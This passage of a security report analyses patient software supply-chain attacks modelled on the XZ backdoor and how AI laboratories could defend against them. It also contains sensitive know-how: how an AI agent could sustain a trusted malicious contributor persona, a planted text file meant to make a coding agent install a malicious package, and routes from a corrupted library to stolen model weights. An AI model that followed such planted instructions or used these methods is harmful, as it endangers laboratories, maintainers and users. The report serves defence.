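Jia Tan had already used simple automation to find things to fix. Przymus and Durieux noticed that he used a grammar checker to find typos and fixed warnings from the project's build tools. They argue that attackers could use language models to produce believable contributions and build false credibility. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool rather than the person, as projects do with Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to dependencies. That might work for honest contributors, but an attacker would not admit to using a tool.

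By 2026 many people were using AI to build a record of contributions, though usually for ordinary reasons. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes how somebody can ask Anthropic's Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit the fixes. The person doesn't have to use the software or care about it. Neil, who maintains open-source software, suspects many do this to impress employers. He mentions one contributor whose GitHub profile had been almost empty from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before he wrote.

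In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026) reports something similar from Apache DataFusion, a data-processing project. Most of the AI-written pull requests he sees come from inexperienced people, many with almost no GitHub history. One day he received three for the same problem. He thinks most of the senders mean well, but he still has to work out whether anyone checked the agent's work.

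The quality of such work is improving. In November 2026 the programmer Miguel de Icaza estimated that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal software involved AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls that the early fixes were often fundamentally wrong, but says that most from the past year have come close to what he wants. He once found a copy of his project in which somebody had apparently set an autonomous agent to fix every open issue, but its owner never submitted the results. In the other cases a person seems to have chosen the project and run the account, so they are evidence of people using AI to build a reputation, not of agents doing so on their own.

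Contributions that take little effort help an attacker only while maintainers see them as a sign of commitment, and that may be changing. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the projects Flue and tldraw now refuse pull requests from outsiders, partly because most are AI-generated, and have their own agents write the changes instead. GitHub also lets maintainers restrict pull requests to people they have already added to the project. Chiang argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that these limits reduce submissions but do nothing about trusted accounts that turn out to be malicious.

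They could even make an established persona more valuable, because new competitors would find it harder to get in. The flood of patches also leaves maintainers with more to review. Saucer says reviewers' time has been the bottleneck for as long as he has worked on DataFusion. An attacker could exploit this by offering to review other people's code, as Jia Tan did two weeks after his first patch. An overworked maintainer would find it hard to refuse a competent reviewer, whether or not a person was behind the account.

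### Keeping a persona trusted for months

Nobody seems to have tested publicly whether an AI agent can keep a maintainer's trust for months. The agent would have to remember what it had said in public and in private, and explain its mistakes convincingly, as Jia Tan had to when Collin questioned him about a badly built release archive. If several agents took turns, each would have to continue from the last without an obvious change of character. The agents in AISI's test passed accounts to one another, but over a few days at most, and they had little trust to preserve.

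Part of Jia Tan's role may be fairly easy for an AI agent. Until the attack, the agent would mostly have to write decent patches, answer questions and do no harm, and coding agents already do much of this. Its operator could leave the malicious plan out of its instructions until then, so the agent couldn't reveal it. This would make waiting easier, which helps impatient attackers most, but the operator would still need to leave the persona alone for a year or more.

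Researchers could study this without repeating the Minnesota mistake. A project's leaders could agree to let AI-run personas contribute for a year, tell reviewers in advance that some newcomers would be fake, and block any harmful change before it reached users. The results would probably understate the danger, though, because reviewers who knew about the test would be warier of a helpful stranger than Collin had any reason to be in 2021.

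## Surveys and incident reports: the open-source software AI laboratories depend on

Jia Tan found an exhausted maintainer working alone on a library that most Linux systems use. Many other important projects depend on one or two people, and AI laboratories build on a lot of open-source software. The known attacks on AI packages were mostly quick, though. An attacker who gets a corrupted library into a laboratory must also get past several more barriers before copying a model's weights.

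### Projects with one or two regular contributors

Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reported that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers. The article probably draws on a count by sheets.works from the same month, which has matching figures. *The people holding up the internet* examined the full history of 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers depend on, and found that 11 had only one or two people who had made at least ten changes in the past year.

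The sample in Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) is small, and Linux Stans chose the projects itself. Even with a random sample of 23, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 67%. The count is also weak evidence about pay. Eight of the projects had no grant or sponsorship in the four public funding sources that Linux Stans checked, but somebody may still pay the people who work on them. One of the one-person projects, the administrators' tool sudo, has a donated budget of about $61,700 a year.

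XZ Utils is among the eight without visible funding. Collin is again its only regular contributor and wrote 97% of the changes in 2025. Linux Stans contrasts this with the response to Heartbleed, a serious flaw researchers found in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, after which the Linux Foundation raised $5.4 million within two months.

In 2023 Jia Tan made 304 changes to XZ Utils and Collin made 172. By these counts the project had become healthier, since it had two busy contributors instead of one. Such counts can help identify overworked maintainers, but an infiltrator who does useful work also makes a project look healthier.

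A larger study, Census III, draws on more than 12 million observations of the open-source software that companies use. Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026) reports the study's finding that in 64% of the most-used projects, four or fewer developers write 80% of the commits. This broader definition would include the database SQLite, whose team of four is in a much better position than Collin was.

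Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, surveyed maintainers about their pay in 2023. *You Are All On The Hobbyists Maintainers' Turf Now* reports that 60% of them described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, 23% as semi-professionals and 13% as professionals. Collin would have been among the unpaid hobbyists.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* puts the number of packages that depend on XZ at nearly 30,000, including those that need it only through other software. That figure gives an idea of how far a corrupted version could spread, but the backdoor itself would have attacked only OpenSSH.

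### What maintainers have time to check

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers that the Linux Foundation published in October 2026. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of the changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated. They worried more about burnout than about the code. The estimates are impressions, and the survey question grouped low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, which may be good.

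About a quarter of maintainers had no check for AI-assisted code. The rest read it themselves or trusted contributors they knew, a group that would have included Jia Tan at XZ Utils.

The load may not keep growing everywhere. Three in four maintainers already use AI tools to help vet what they receive. In 2025, the maintainer of curl, a data transfer program, said the project was overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026 these had stopped, and he was getting more and more good reports from people using AI to help write them.

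### The layers of an AI laboratory's software

Laboratories rarely publish complete lists of the software they run. The table below gives well-known examples, though some laboratories write their own versions of these programs.

| Layer | Example | What malicious code there could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | XZ Utils, OpenSSH | Logins and files on every machine that runs it |
| Python packages | NumPy, for numerical work | Whatever the program that loads the package can read |
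| Training framework | PyTorch | The weights, while a model is training |
| Inference server | vLLM, which runs trained models | The weights and users' requests |
| Gateway | LiteLLM, which passes requests to many companies' models | Requests, and the keys that give access to those models |
| Coding-agent extension | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant | A developer's files and credentials |

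Python's standard library includes a module for XZ files that normally loads liblzma, so a laboratory's Python programs could have loaded the backdoored version as well. The backdoor would have done nothing there, but an attacker with a different target could have written it to act inside Python.

PyTorch would be harder for a persona to take over than XZ Utils because it has thousands of contributors and a foundation behind it. But it also has many dependencies, some of them much smaller projects. In its guide to protecting model weights, which defines the five attacker classes, RAND (2024) judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because of such dependencies.

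A laboratory that tried to list all its dependencies would probably miss some. Vlad Miricioiu, who runs the Software Stewardship Lab, has examined companies' dependencies to help them decide which maintainers to pay. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), he explains that some programs contain other people's code in compiled form, which no list of dependencies records. It can also be hard to tell whether anyone still maintains a project.

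### Attacks on AI packages

| Date | Software | Route | What the malicious code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | PyTorch's test version | A public package with the same name as a dependency | Stole files and keys |
| December 2024 | Ultralytics, for image recognition | A flaw in the project's automated builds | Mined cryptocurrency |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM | Credentials stolen through a compromised security scanner | Stole credentials |
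| October 2026 | LiteLLM | A leaked master key | Stole credentials and installed a backdoor |
| October 2026 | Claude Code extension | A tampered copy in another company's marketplace | Surveyed the machine and tried to open a way in |

The PyTorch attacker needed no access to the project. PyTorch's test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted itself. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public store for Python packages, and the standard installer selected it over PyTorch's own. For five days, people who installed the test version on Linux could get the attacker's package, but the stable version was safe.

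At Ultralytics, the attacker hid commands in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code), and the project's automated build system ran them. The malicious code was in the published package but not in the repository.

The second LiteLLM attack is the best documented. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reproduces the developers' timeline. On 27 May they accidentally published a master key for a system that runs their AI agents. They noticed, removed it from view and put it on a list of keys to cancel, but never cancelled it. On 10 October somebody used the key to obtain an access token belonging to the owner of the project's GitHub organisation, and then took tokens from two engineers.

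Eleven days later the attacker disabled the code's protections and redirected the release process to a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 26 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. Copies packaged as ready-made systems stayed on Docker Hub about an hour longer.

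A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. The eleven-day wait may have been deliberate, or the attacker may have just been preparing and got lucky. Nobody knows when the attacker found the key, so the 136 days between its publication and first use are not evidence of patience.

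A tampered Claude Code extension appeared on 29 October in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, and was there for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Anthropic did not build the extension, and an Anthropic employee said that the copies on the company's own channels were clean. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to create a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that starts on the victim's computer and that the attacker can use to access that computer.

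Coding agents also let attackers reach a machine without going through a popular package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* describes a text file, found in a Downloads folder, with instructions meant to make OpenAI's agent Codex install a malicious package. If an agent follows such instructions, the attacker doesn't have to win over a maintainer or steal an account.

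A compromised dependency has reached at least one leading laboratory. OpenAI disclosed in April 2026 that an automated process for signing its Mac apps had downloaded and run the malicious version of axios, the JavaScript package that North Korean hackers hijacked on 31 March. The process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. The company thought the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it as a precaution. It found no sign that they had reached its other systems.

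These attackers used stolen credentials, confusing package names and badly configured automation, and defenders usually found the malicious code within hours or days. None of them seems to have created a fake volunteer identity and spent years earning trust. Slow attacks are harder to notice, so AI packages may contain some that nobody has found.

### From a corrupted library to the weights

An attacker first needs the laboratory to install the corrupted version. It could arrive on a developer's laptop, on a build server that turns source code into finished programs, or in the system image that a laboratory copies to every machine in a cluster. Any checks the laboratory makes on new versions have to miss it. Freund found the XZ backdoor before most servers had installed it.

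The malicious code then has to communicate with the attacker. The XZ backdoor relied on incoming connections to OpenSSH, so it would have been useless on a server that accepts no outside connections, until the attacker entered the network some other way. The Claude Code extension tried to connect outwards, which gets past a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic. A laboratory can stop this by also restricting outgoing connections.

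If the first machine is a laptop or a build server, the attacker still has to reach the cluster that trains or serves the model. That usually takes a developer's credentials or the ability to change code the cluster will run. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. The LiteLLM attacker got past a similar rule by holding two people's tokens.

A backdoor like the one in XZ could make this step much easier. If the laptop, the build server and the cluster all ran the corrupted login service, the attacker could use the same private key to enter each in turn, wherever one machine could connect to the next. RAND asks laboratories to have two, four or eight independent layers of defence, depending on the threat, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Layers that share a backdoored library do not meet this requirement, because the same backdoor could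 defeat all of them.

An attacker on the cluster still has to read the weights. RAND's recommendations for stopping criminal groups and insiders forbid even authorised staff from reading them directly. Staff instead send requests through an interface that makes copying difficult, so the attacker must find a flaw in the interface or bypass it. A corrupted training framework or inference server already bypasses it, because such software has to handle the weights to work. RAND therefore wants any code that handles the weights to contain as little outside software as possible. It adds that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings would break its rules, because they give full access.

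Finally, the attacker has to get the weights, which may take up a terabyte or more, out of the network. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second can carry a terabyte in about two and a quarter hours, so an attacker in a hurry could manage it if nobody limited or watched outgoing traffic. RAND suggests limits that would make it much slower, and the table shows how long some of its examples would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model or a compressed copy a quarter of that size. To make the smaller copy, the attacker would keep 4 of the 16 bits in each weight, which can still leave a fairly capable model.

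| Limit on what can leave | Full copy (1 TB) | Compressed copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour from a server | 285 years | 71 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher's account | 83 years | 21 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, 50 researchers' accounts | 20 months | 5 months |
| 5% of the full size a year, enforced by hardware | 20 years | 5 years |

RAND gives the allowance of one gigabyte per researcher as an example, along with a cap of 50 accounts. Stealing the weights through one account would be hopeless, but if all 50 researchers used the same corrupted library, the attacker might be able to use every account's allowance at once. The theft would then take 20 months, less time than Jia Tan spent on XZ Utils. It would succeed only if the monitoring missed it throughout and the researchers left their allowances unused. RAND also tells laboratories setting such limits to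 assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the full file, and it suggests a much stricter total for the whole server.

Limits on copying speed help protect a model by making it take longer to steal. They work well against thieves who expect to be discovered within hours. A patient attacker can wait, though the stolen model may be out of date before the copy is complete.

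Ideas are easier to steal than weights because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and conversations, and can leak through channels that carry very little data. An attacker with malicious code on a researcher's laptop might find some of them without access to the cluster.

### RAND's supply-chain measures applied to XZ

RAND sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table applies the supply-chain measures to XZ Utils as it was in February 2024, before the backdoor was discovered.

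| Level | Main supply-chain measures | Result for XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the reputation of important software | Passes |
| SL2 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | Unclear, because XZ had no vendor |
| SL3 | List all software; accept only suppliers as secure as the laboratory | Appears on the list; fails the supplier rule if taken literally |
| SL4 | Allow only reviewed software, built in a protected and recorded way | Fails the build rule; a review might miss the backdoor |
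| SL5 | Use only in-house software or extremely reliable sources | Probably fails |

At SL1, the security team asks whether trusted organisations have tried, tested and adopted the software, and compares its reputation with that of the alternatives. XZ Utils would have passed easily, since Debian, Red Hat and the Linux kernel had used it for years. But those organisations had mostly formed their opinion of the project before Jia Tan joined. A reputation check relies on the past, and the attacker had spent two years coming to share the good reputation that Collin had built.

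SL3 is the first level at which XZ would have failed a strict reading of the rules. It requires any supplier whose code could reach sensitive material to have security comparable to the laboratory's own, but Collin was a volunteer who knew his co-maintainer only by an email address. It also requires background checks for employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. No laboratory could screen the maintainers of every library in Linux that way, so a laboratory would probably have made an exception for XZ and hundreds of other projects.

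SL4 requires a thorough review of each application, with an exception for important business needs. It also requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for recording how and where a program was built. Jia Tan made the release tarballs on a machine he controlled, which the standard would not have allowed. But RAND warns that SLSA does not stop a supplier from deliberately including malicious code, and does not cover a program's dependencies, which the laboratory has to check separately. A maintainer in Jia Tan's position could have tried to hide the whole backdoor in the repository and let an approved service build it.

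Some of the timing rules also affect patient and impatient attackers differently. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours before approval, so that several people can see them. This wait would have been a problem for the LiteLLM attacker, who published about an hour and a half after changing the release process, but it would have delayed Jia Tan by only a day.

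To meet SL1, a laboratory must install software updates on its corporate devices within two weeks, and higher levels set shorter deadlines. These rules protect against known flaws, which attackers exploit quickly. But the XZ backdoor was in public releases for 34 days before anyone discovered it. If it had been in a stable edition during that time, a laboratory that met the deadlines would have installed it.

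At SL5, a laboratory can avoid much of the problem by writing its own software, but it then has to maintain everything it writes or adapts. *What makes some open source updates so difficult?* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google study of how local patches and dependencies add to the work of updating open-source packages. RAND considered SL5 as a whole impossible to achieve in 2024. In their later guide, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also place the heaviest supply-chain measures at the top two levels, and say that organisations may need government help to reach those levels.

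RAND lists XZ among past supply-chain attacks but describes it as a common Linux SSH utility with a backdoor that a project maintainer had "unknowingly incorporated". XZ Utils is not an SSH program, and the maintainer, Jia Tan, added the backdoor deliberately.

### What laboratories say about their dependencies

Laboratories' public security policies mention dependencies only in general terms. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties security requirements to how dangerous a model could be, called for securing the software supply chain for model development. It listed software inventories and controls on which programs may run as likely measures. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels as a guide to how much security different models need. Neither policy names the packages the company reviews or explains how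 the company would judge a volunteer maintainer.

An attack like XZ is also hard to classify under Anthropic's policy. Its standard for models that could seriously help someone make weapons covered state attackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic. Planting a backdoor in a common Linux library is a broad method, but if the attacker later uses it to enter Anthropic's network, the attack becomes targeted.

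Socket, a security company that sells tools for scanning dependencies, lists Anthropic as a customer on the site that carries its *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). This is slight evidence of daily practice, and it suggests that Anthropic pays for some automated checking. But a customer list is advertising, and it doesn't show which of Anthropic's systems the tool covers or whether anyone reads the code of a library with a good reputation.

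## Evaluations of defences: which ones work against a patient contributor

Many security measures check that a release comes from someone entitled to publish it. Jia Tan would have passed these checks, because by May 2023 he was entitled to publish XZ Utils. A more useful test of a defence against patient attackers is whether it still works when the attacker is a trusted maintainer and has plenty of time. Hardly anyone has tested defences under that condition, so most of the evidence comes from working out how each would have performed against the XZ attack.

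Lins and colleagues divided the attack into five stages and discussed which known measures might have interrupted it. The table matches the main measures to the stages where they would act.

| Stage | What happened at XZ | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Building trust | Jia Tan sent patches while other accounts pressed Collin | Paying maintainers, helping overloaded ones, checking identities |
| Preparation | He became the contact for Google's testing service and turned off ifunc there | Approval by a second person |
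| Injection | He added the test files that held the backdoor | Approval by a second person, test files made from readable commands |
| Deployment | He published altered tarballs, and other accounts urged distributions to adopt them | Building from the repository, reproducible builds, audits of dependencies |
| Exploitation | The backdoor took over a function in OpenSSH | Isolating library code |

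Lins and colleagues wrote within weeks of the discovery and called their analysis preliminary. They expected attackers to have other routes even if projects adopted every measure.

### Measures that mainly stop thieves

Two-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a hardware key. It makes a stolen password much less useful, but it would not have stopped Jia Tan, who would have had his own key.

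Signed commits have the same limitation. In 2021 attackers broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites, and added a backdoor, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026). Requiring a developer's cryptographic signature on every commit would have made this harder, because the attackers would also have needed a developer's key. But Jia Tan already had a signing key that Linux distributions accepted.

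Trusted publishing removes the long-lived password that a project would otherwise use to upload releases. The project tells the package store in advance which automated build may publish, and the store gives that build a credential that soon expires. This leaves a thief less to steal, but a maintainer who can change the code and start the build can still publish anything.

Signed provenance is a tamper-evident record of how a release was made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* explains that under the SLSA standard, this record covers the build service, its instructions and settings, and fingerprints of the dependencies. A related system, Sigstore, replaces permanent signing keys with temporary ones tied to a person's existing login, and records each signature in a public log. Owners can check this log for releases they did not make. At XZ, the log would have correctly shown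 that a co-maintainer made the release.

A distribution that insisted on provenance would at least have refused the tarballs that Jia Tan built on his own machine.

### What a cooldown would have done

A cooldown is a rule against installing a new software version until it has been public for a set number of days. In that time, security companies or other users may find malicious code and get the version removed. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which someone published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages. Developers download these packages more than 2 billion times a week, but the malicious versions were available for only about two hours. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in late 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had windows of opportunity of less than a week, according to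 *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Such counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they probably make waiting look more effective than it is.

The XZ backdoor took much longer to find. The table shows how long each version would have been installable before Freund's disclosure on 29 March 2024, for someone who waited the given number of days after its release.

| Wait | Version 5.6.0 | Version 5.6.1 |
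|---|---|---|
| None | 34 days | 20 days |
| 3 days | 31 days | 17 days |
| 7 days | 27 days | 13 days |
| 14 days | 20 days | 6 days |
| 21 days | 13 days | Blocked |
| 35 days | Blocked | Blocked |

The security company Snyk waits a fixed 21 days before its automatic upgrades, the longest built-in wait that *package managers need to cool down* lists. Even that wait would have blocked only version 5.6.1. XZ reached users through Linux distributions, where these tools don't operate, so the table only illustrates how waits of different lengths compare with the time it took to find the backdoor.

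*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to update rely on others to install new versions first. Automated scanners partly remove this reliance because they can examine a release before anyone depends on it. But Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a development edition of Debian. If he had waited 14 days for each update, he might not have found it until about 11 April, much closer to that month's stable releases.

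A patient attacker can outlast any cooldown that users will tolerate. A 14-day cooldown lowers the present value of a $5 million prize by about 0.6% for the hypothetical patient attacker and 4% for the impatient one. GitHub concedes that a cooldown "does little against attacks that play a longer game".

Waiting to update also delays fixes, so Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, proposes security updates immediately. A trusted maintainer might try to exploit this exemption by announcing a malicious release as a security fix.

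*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 had adopted a cooldown, most often of seven days. Another project had misspelt the setting, so its updates were not delayed. In July, a three-day cooldown became the default, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Tanaka and colleagues say that their study is not evidence that cooldowns prevent attacks.

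Against thieves, the case is still good. A three-day wait would easily have kept out the malicious versions of axios.

### Checking the code and the build

The trigger for the XZ backdoor was only in the release tarballs, so a distribution that built from the repository would have got a clean library. Building from the repository would have stopped the attack at deployment, and no other defence has such direct evidence from XZ. Packagers have to do some extra work, because they must run build tools that the maintainer would otherwise have run.

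Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 were built from the archive that a hosting site generates directly from the repository, and they could not trace the source of nine others. Some projects have no public repository. The generated archives also lack a developer's signature, so their users must trust the hosting site.

An attacker who knew that distributions were building from the repository would put the trigger in the repository. This would be riskier for the attacker because other people read changes to the repository, though a busy reader could still miss a few obscure lines in a build file.

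A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. This lets anyone check whether a build server has added anything to the compiled program. But Lins and colleagues point out that reproducibility doesn't help if the tarball is already compromised, since everyone who compiles it gets the same backdoor.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, argues that an additional comparison would solve this. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) summarises the method, which is to rebuild the package from an independently obtained copy of the source and check that the two results match. The comparison might have found nothing on NixOS, a Linux distribution, because the malicious script inserted the backdoor only into Debian and RPM packages, but it could have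 been more useful on Debian. The method mainly requires engineering work, since developers have to remove harmless differences, such as dates that the build tools write into their output.

Software can also compare a new compiled library with an older one, without considering who wrote the code. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarise the differences between XZ Utils 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. Both models ranked the malicious functions among the five most suspicious of the 79 compared. GPT-5 judged the update malicious from either model's summaries, but GPT-5 mini judged it harmless from its own.

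The result is promising, but GPT-5 came out after the attack had become famous and may have recognised it. Version 5.4.7 also came out after the discovery, so a defender in February 2024 would have had to use 5.4.6. The test covered only one malicious update, so it doesn't measure how often the method would flag honest ones.

### A second reviewer

GitHub can require a second person to approve each change. If XZ Utils had used this rule, Collin would have had to approve the test files that held the backdoor, but people can't read compressed data. Lins and colleagues suggest storing readable commands that generate test files, instead of the files themselves. A reviewer could then at least ask what an odd command was for.

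Reviewers may also defer to someone with an official role in a project. When Jia Tan asked Google's OSS-Fuzz to stop testing ifunc, a program labelled the request ready to merge because he was a listed contact for XZ with a history of contributions. The OSS-Fuzz maintainers then approved it quickly. An independent reviewer who distrusted everyone equally might have asked more questions, but would also have delayed a lot of honest work.

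Even a careful reviewer has trouble telling malice from error. Participants at an industry meeting summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) noted that people can infer the intent of a change only from its results, and that an honest bug can cause the same harm as a deliberate one. The Minnesota review supports this, since it found many faulty patches by people who meant well.

The main obstacle to requiring a second reviewer is that small projects lack skilled people with time to review. A patient attacker might also pose as the second reviewer under another persona. Companies can avoid relying on a fake reviewer by reviewing software themselves before they use it. Lins and colleagues mention Cargo Vet, a tool that checks a project's dependencies against audits by people the project trusts, so that several organisations can share the work of auditing.

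### Limiting what a library can reach

The XZ backdoor could not attack OpenSSH on distributions where OpenSSH did not load liblzma, and the systemd change would have extended that protection to other distributions. Removing a dependency takes developers' time, sometimes removes a feature, and leaves the attacker free to try a different library. But it works even if nobody notices the attack. Przymus and Durieux list several projects that began cutting dependencies after XZ, including GNU binutils, a set of programming tools.

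Isolation means running a library in a separate process with few permissions. It would have taken effect at the exploitation stage, because code confined to another process could not have changed OpenSSH's table of functions. The technique works on a large scale. Android's developers isolated its media-decoding code after the serious Stagefright flaw, and web browsers isolate their own components. Lins and colleagues think the slowdown is manageable and that the larger burden is the custom engineering each program needs.

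Isolation fails if the attacker controls its settings, as Jia Tan did with Landlock. The limits therefore have to come from the program that uses the library, or from the operating system.

At an AI laboratory, limits on outgoing traffic would be the last defence to act, once an attacker was already on a machine that held model weights. They would not have stopped anyone from running commands through the XZ backdoor, but they would have slowed the copying of large files, provided they also covered replies sent over the login connection. RAND's example limits would stretch the theft of a full set of weights over 20 months or more. Such limits inconvenience researchers, who often need to move large files. The case for them rests mostly on arithmetic, because there seems to be no published test of them against a skilled attacker.

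### Looking for unusual contributors

Welsh and colleagues searched XZ's records for behaviour that might have warned people about Jia Tan. They measured the size of his changes and his writing style, and built a network linking authors to the files they had edited. His position in the network became more central at about the time of the malicious changes. The last of those changes came at unusual hours, but so had some of his harmless code. The researchers also scored the tone of his messages. Most of the negative ones were in the writing style that became common from mid-2023.

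One study proposes a program that would compare a project's network at two dates, pick out files where a developer's influence and relationships had both changed, and send those files for security testing. The study did not build or test the program. It compared Jia Tan's commits mainly with Collin's, so its results don't show how often honest developers produce the same signs. Any new co-maintainer who does the job well will also become more central in the network.

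Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, put the histories of XZ Utils and 19 similar projects into a database and looked for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining. Of 1,996 people who had opened pull requests, 40 had merged their own work unreviewed. Filtering for newer contributors left Jia Tan and three legitimate developers. Another search, for people who had written a large share of a project in a small part of its history, also left Jia Tan and three legitimate developers.

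One honest developer looked more suspicious than Jia Tan. They first merged their own work after two months, against Jia Tan's ten, and had done so 43 times, against his 24. Nealon found that the previous maintainer had met this developer in person and handed the project over to them. Przymus and Durieux similarly conclude that Jia Tan's behaviour was hard to distinguish from that of a keen and skilled volunteer.

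Nealon set the filters knowing what had happened at XZ, so they would probably do worse on the next attacker. The filters could have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, when he first merged his own pull request, but an investigator would have found only useful work at that point. They also exclude anyone who contributes for two years before merging their own work, so a more patient attacker could avoid them by waiting.

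### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a detector screens 100,000 contributors, ten of whom are malicious personas, and flags eight of the ten. These numbers are invented, but the false-alarm rate of 0.15% comes from Nealon's search for self-merged work, which flagged three of 1,995 people other than Jia Tan. That rate is optimistic because Nealon adjusted the search to the same data.

The detector would flag eight attackers and about 150 honest people, so only about 5% of the people it flagged would be attackers. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

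| Malicious personas | False-alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Honest people flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15% | 8 | 150 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.8 on average | 150 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 8 | 1,500 | 0.5% |

If each investigation took two working days (another assumption), the 158 alarms in the top row would take about 1.4 person-years, most of it spent investigating innocent people who had contributed a lot.

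A 5% chance is far too low to justify accusing someone, but it might justify reading their next release more closely. Welsh and colleagues would use their signals in roughly this way, to decide which code should get resource-intensive testing.

### Identity checks and vouching

New names and email accounts are easy to create, but a convincing legal identity is harder to obtain. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could require digital proof of identity before making someone a maintainer, perhaps through the European Union's eIDAS system. At XZ, this check would have applied in 2022, when Collin was preparing to promote Jia Tan.

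A state could probably give its operator genuine documents in a false name. Other attackers could steal an identity or pay someone to lend one, much as the Drift thieves apparently used intermediaries. Identity checks would therefore do more against small groups than against the most capable attackers. They could also endanger honest developers, such as those writing privacy tools under governments that oppose such tools.

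Vouching relies on existing members to judge a newcomer. Debian's maintainers, for example, meet someone before accepting their key. The anonymity network Tor is stricter, and only a small group of people whom its community knows personally run the servers that decide, by majority, which machines belong to the network. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes having people certify software rather than contributors, so that programmers and AI agents can build from reviewed parts. Nobody seems to have measured how often a determined impostor gets through any of these schemes.

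Identity checks would also make punishment a more credible threat, because a contributor whose real name is unknown has little reason to fear it. A participant in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* proposed a penalty for malicious commits, and Lins and colleagues discuss prosecution as a deterrent.

### Paid maintainers and shared control

Paying maintainers could have hindered the XZ operation at the start. Lins and colleagues argue that a financially secure maintainer has more time for review, feels less need to give sensitive jobs to strangers and would cost more to bribe. They also suggest that companies lend developers to overloaded projects. Langel told Bansal and Scott that maintenance needed to be "professionalized and properly supported". These arguments are plausible, but no study seems to have compared attacks on funded and unfunded projects. Collin's difficulties included his health, so money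 alone might not have been enough, though a paid colleague could have let him rest.

The sums need not be large. In the middle cost estimate, the attacker spent $25,000 a year on a quarter of an engineer's time. The same money could pay an honest engineer for as much work. A laboratory, or several together, could support 100 small projects at that rate for $2.5 million a year.

Shared control means nobody can publish a release alone. It works against a patient maintainer only if the other people are independent and check the work. XZ Utils had two maintainers by the end of 2022, but one was the attacker, who could publish releases by himself. After the attack, a long-standing contributor to Gentoo and XZ Utils became the second maintainer. Collin still makes nearly all the changes, so this may provide a check on releases without reducing his workload much.

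### An order of priority for an AI laboratory

A laboratory should start with two-factor login, short-lived credentials and a cooldown of about a week. These measures would not have stopped Jia Tan, but they are fairly easy to adopt, and most known attacks on AI packages involved stolen credentials or other quick methods.

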